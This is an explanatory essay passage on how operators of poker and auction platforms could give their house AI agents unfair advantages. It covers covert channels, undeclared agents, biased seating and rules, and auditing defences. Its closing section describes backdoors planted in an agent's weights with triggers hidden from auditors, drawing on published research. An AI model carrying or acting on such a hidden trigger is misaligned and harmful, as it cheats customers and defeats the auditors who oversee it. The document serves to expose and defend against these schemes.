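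Lampson doubted that anybody could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. For customers who could accept some leakage, he suggested the less demanding alternative of limiting how much information the channels could carry.

The US Defense Department's criteria for trusted computers treated channels of up to one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. That rate is far too fast for poker, because an opponent's hole cards fit into 11 bits and would leak in 11 seconds. Even a channel carrying a tenth of a bit per second would leak a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes.

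The current catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lets each organisation set its own maximum bandwidth for covert channels (Open Security Architecture, *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis*). This control is not in the low, moderate or high baselines, which are the standard sets of controls (CSF Tools, *SC-31*), so an operator could meet the high baseline without looking for covert channels.

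A sealed-bid auction shows how much a very slow channel can be worth. The house agent and one rival each value the item at a random amount between 0 and 1, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. The rival bids half its value, which is its best bid if the house agent does the same. The rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1/2.

With no leak, if the house agent values the item at v and bids b, it wins with probability 2b, so its average profit is 2b(v − b). This is largest at b = v/2, where it equals v²/2. Averaged over all values of v, the profit is 1/6.

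**One bit.** The server tells the agent whether the rival's bid exceeds 1/4.

- If it does not, a bid of b wins with probability 4b. The best bid is v/2, up to a maximum of 1/4, which is certain to win. The profit is v² when v is below 1/2 and v − 1/4 above that. These two ranges contribute 1/24 and 1/4, a total of 7/24.
- If it does, a bid of b wins with probability 4b − 1. An agent with v below 1/4 stays out. Otherwise the best bid is v/2 + 1/8, up to a maximum of 1/2. The profit is (v − 1/4)² when v is between 1/4 and 3/4, and v − 1/2 above that. These ranges contribute 1/24 and 3/32, a total of 13/96.

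Both answers are equally likely, so the average profit is (7/24 + 13/96)/2 = 41/192, or 28% more than with no leak.

If the agent sees the rival's exact bid B, it wins at that price whenever its own value v is greater than B. For a given B, its average profit is (1 − B)²/2. Averaging this over bids from 0 to 1/2 gives 7/24, which is 75% more than it earns with no leak.

The same method works for two or three bits, which let the agent identify the quarter or eighth of the range that contains the rival's bid. The table assumes that the highest possible value is $1,000.

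| What the agent learns about the rival's bid | Average profit | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $167 | none |
| One bit | $214 | 28% |
| Two bits | $249 | 49% |
| Three bits | $269 | 62% |
| The exact bid | $292 | 75% |

The first leaked bit provides more than a third of the whole advantage. A limit of a tenth of a bit per second would let that bit through in ten seconds, and an auction may last for days. The limit therefore has to apply to each auction or hand instead of each second, and it has to be less than one bit.

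In this auction, one bit can at most double the agent's profit. An agent that receives one bit has two bidding plans, one for each value of the bit. Either plan would earn at most 1/6 if the agent used it every time, and a sensible bidder never loses money on an auction, so the two plans together earn at most 2/6. This argument does not work in poker, where players can lose money on a hand. In the earlier toy game, an honest agent broke even, and a single bit saying whether the rival held High or Low was worth $5 a hand.

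An average limit is no safer. If the rules allow one late message in every 100 hands, the server could use that delay during the largest pot to signal to the agent that the opponent is bluffing.

### Do AI agents profit from private information?

The calculation assumes that the house agent perfectly uses what it learns. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to such information in simulated markets, usually with copies of one model playing every role.

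In their auctions, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and each pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was high enough. Everybody knew how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked. The sellers' share of the gains fell when the researchers gave the exact figures only to the buyers, and rose when they gave them only to the sellers. This happened with all four models in this part of the study.

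The bargaining results depended on who made the first offer. A seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value exchanged two, four or six messages about one item. With two messages, one side names a price and the other accepts or rejects it. With all ten models, sellers who went first earned more when they knew the buyer's exact value than when both sides knew only that a profitable price existed. When the buyer went first, knowing the exact value did not help sellers with nine of the ten models. This makes sense because a seller that can only accept or reject an offer mainly needs to know its own cost.

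These experiments are small, with 15 markets for each comparison in bargaining and in the one-sided auction test. The one-sided bargaining test also gave the uninformed agent less information than in the comparison case, which may explain some of the difference. But the auction results agree in direction with the calculation, and they suggest that a leak is worth most to an agent that still has to choose a price.

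An operator might propose to end the advantage by showing every participant's hidden information to all the others, but in the main auction experiment this lowered the total gains from trade for nine of the ten models. With Claude Opus 5.5, the gains fell from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%, because sellers asked for more, buyers offered less, and fewer pairs agreed on a price.

### House agents that the operator does not declare

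An operator could let its declared agent play honestly, publish replays that show no cheating, and cheat for profit through an undeclared agent posing as a human player.

Undeclared agents in a marketplace can pool what each of them sees. Suppose the operator secretly runs three restaurants, and a shopper is willing to pay up to $22 for a meal. The restaurants quote $24, $21 and $18, and the shopper's agent rejects the first and keeps talking to the other two. The operator now knows roughly how much the shopper will pay, although each restaurant saw only its own conversation.

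Ownership checks are the usual defence against hidden accounts. An outside firm can verify each account holder's identity and compare the names with lists of the operator's staff, directors, contractors and affiliates. This shows that each account holder exists and does not work for the operator. It does not show who runs the software on the account or keeps the winnings, and people will lend their names for a fee. Still, an operator with 20 hidden accounts would need 20 willing people, any of whom might reveal the arrangement.

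Payment tracing starts by comparing account balances with the money paid in and out. If customers have deposited $500,000 and withdrawn $380,000, and the site has taken $40,000 in fees, the balances in all accounts should total $80,000. If they total $95,000, the operator has credited accounts with $15,000 that nobody deposited. Some of that may be sign-up bonuses, so the operator should list these separately for the auditor to check.

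A more careful operator would fund Maria's account with a real deposit. The operator would then have to get the money back after she won, and an auditor can look for accounts that withdraw to the same bank account or card. Following the money further requires records that banks and payment companies hold. A regulator or the police may be able to demand those records, but an auditor hired by the operator usually cannot.

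Customers can run their statistical tests on every opponent, declared or not, but hidden agents can spread their play across many accounts. The customer who needed about 740 hands to tell a call rate of 55% from one of 65% would learn very little from testing 100 accounts that each played 20 hands. Pooling all opponents doesn't help much either. If hidden agents play 1% of the hands, the gap between the two rates shrinks from 10 percentage points to 0.1, and the customer needs about 7.5 million hands to detect it.

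None of these checks can rule out hidden accounts, but they make such accounts expensive and risky to run.

### Seating, turns and rules

The operator also chooses which customers its agent plays. Suppose an honest house agent wins 20 big blinds per 100 hands from weak customers and loses 5 to strong ones. If half the customers are weak and the site seats them at random, the agent wins 7.5 on average. If the site uses its records to seat the agent only with weak customers, the agent wins 20. At a table with a $2 big blind, that raises its winnings from $15 to $40 per 100 hands without showing it any opponent's hidden cards.

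The operator could use its records to seat its agent with weak customers. A promise about what the agent receives between the deal and the end of the hand does not cover this, because the seating happens before the deal. To prevent it, a site could fix the list of waiting players and then draw seats using a public randomness beacon. An auditor could also check past seating. If half the customers are weak, an agent seated at random with one opponent 400 times should face a weak customer about 200 times, with a standard deviation of 10, so 260 would be very hard to explain by chance. The operator also must not pull its agent from the table whenever a strong customer sits down, unless it relies only on what any customer could know.

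An operator that chooses who speaks first in bargaining can favor its own agent without leaking any hidden information. Erdogan and colleagues found that when both sides knew only that a profitable price existed, GPT-5.1 sellers took an average of 68.8% of the gains in two-message deals when they went first and 27.4% when the buyer did. Longer talks usually reduced this advantage, but not always. When both sides knew the exact figures and had six messages, Grok 4.7 sellers still took 98.7% of the gains when they went first and 17.4% when they went second.

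Published rules can have the same effect as a leak. Suppose the rules of the sealed-bid auction let the house agent match the best bid after the deadline. The agent wins at the rival's price whenever it values the item at more than that price, so it earns the same 7/24 as an agent that secretly sees the bid. A rival with value v that bids b wins only if the house agent's value is below b, so it earns b(v − b) on average. Its best bid is still half its value, so it cannot protect itself by bidding differently.

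| Average outcome, values up to $1,000 | Fair auction | House agent may match |
|---|---|---|
| House agent's profit | $167 | $292 |
| Rival's profit | $167 | $83 |
| Price the seller receives | $333 | $250 |

Customers can at least read such a rule before they bid. A rule is more dangerous if it lets the operator make choices while it can see the bids, such as when to extend a deadline or how to break a tie. The operator should fix these choices in advance, publish a commitment to the code that applies them, and use a randomness beacon to settle ties.

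### Triggers in the agent's weights

A hidden signal is useful only if the agent responds to it. An operator can train its agent to play cautiously whenever some harmless detail of the feed takes a particular form, such as an unusual order of listings. This is called a backdoor, and the detail is its trigger. Committing to the weights would not reveal the backdoor, because the committed weights would already contain it.

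*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proved that an auditor may be unable to find a backdoor in a trained model. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants a service that changes a few digits of the amount they request and guarantees approval. The bank tests the program on past applications and finds it accurate, because ordinary applications almost never contain the digits that trigger the backdoor.

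Their first method can add a backdoor to any such classifier. The program changes its answer only when the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the company can produce. An auditor who can question the program but not look inside it has no practical way to find even one input where it differs from the honest version.

The second method can hide a trigger even from an auditor who has the complete weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. Telling the resulting model from an honestly trained one would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, and nobody has extended it to the large language models that a house agent would use. But it rules out any general guarantee that inspecting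 weights will reveal a trigger.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) showed that one common kind of backdoor cannot be hidden this well. An attacker often plants a backdoor by labelling training examples, some with the trigger and some without, so that the model learns a rule for telling them apart. Kaneko argues that whatever training procedure the attacker used, a defender with as many labelled examples can run it too and recover the rule.

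Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, the attacker planted it and the defender recovered it. When it depended on a problem believed to be too hard to learn, both failed.

This result is less reassuring for a house agent, because the auditor needs labelled examples of the trigger and the operator will not supply them. The result also does not cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights or plants through the random numbers, and an operator that trains its own agent controls both.

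Goldwasser and colleagues considered several ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. A little extra training may not help, since their signature-based backdoors survive it. Adding random noise to the inputs can work, but only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. A dishonest trainer who knows the noise in advance can also plan around it.

They also suggested that the customer could check the training and supply the random numbers. If the operator adds only a short period of training to a public model from a company with no stake in the games, an auditor could repeat that training and choose its random numbers. The auditor would still have to read the training data for examples that teach a trigger, and trust that the original model has no trigger the operator could use.
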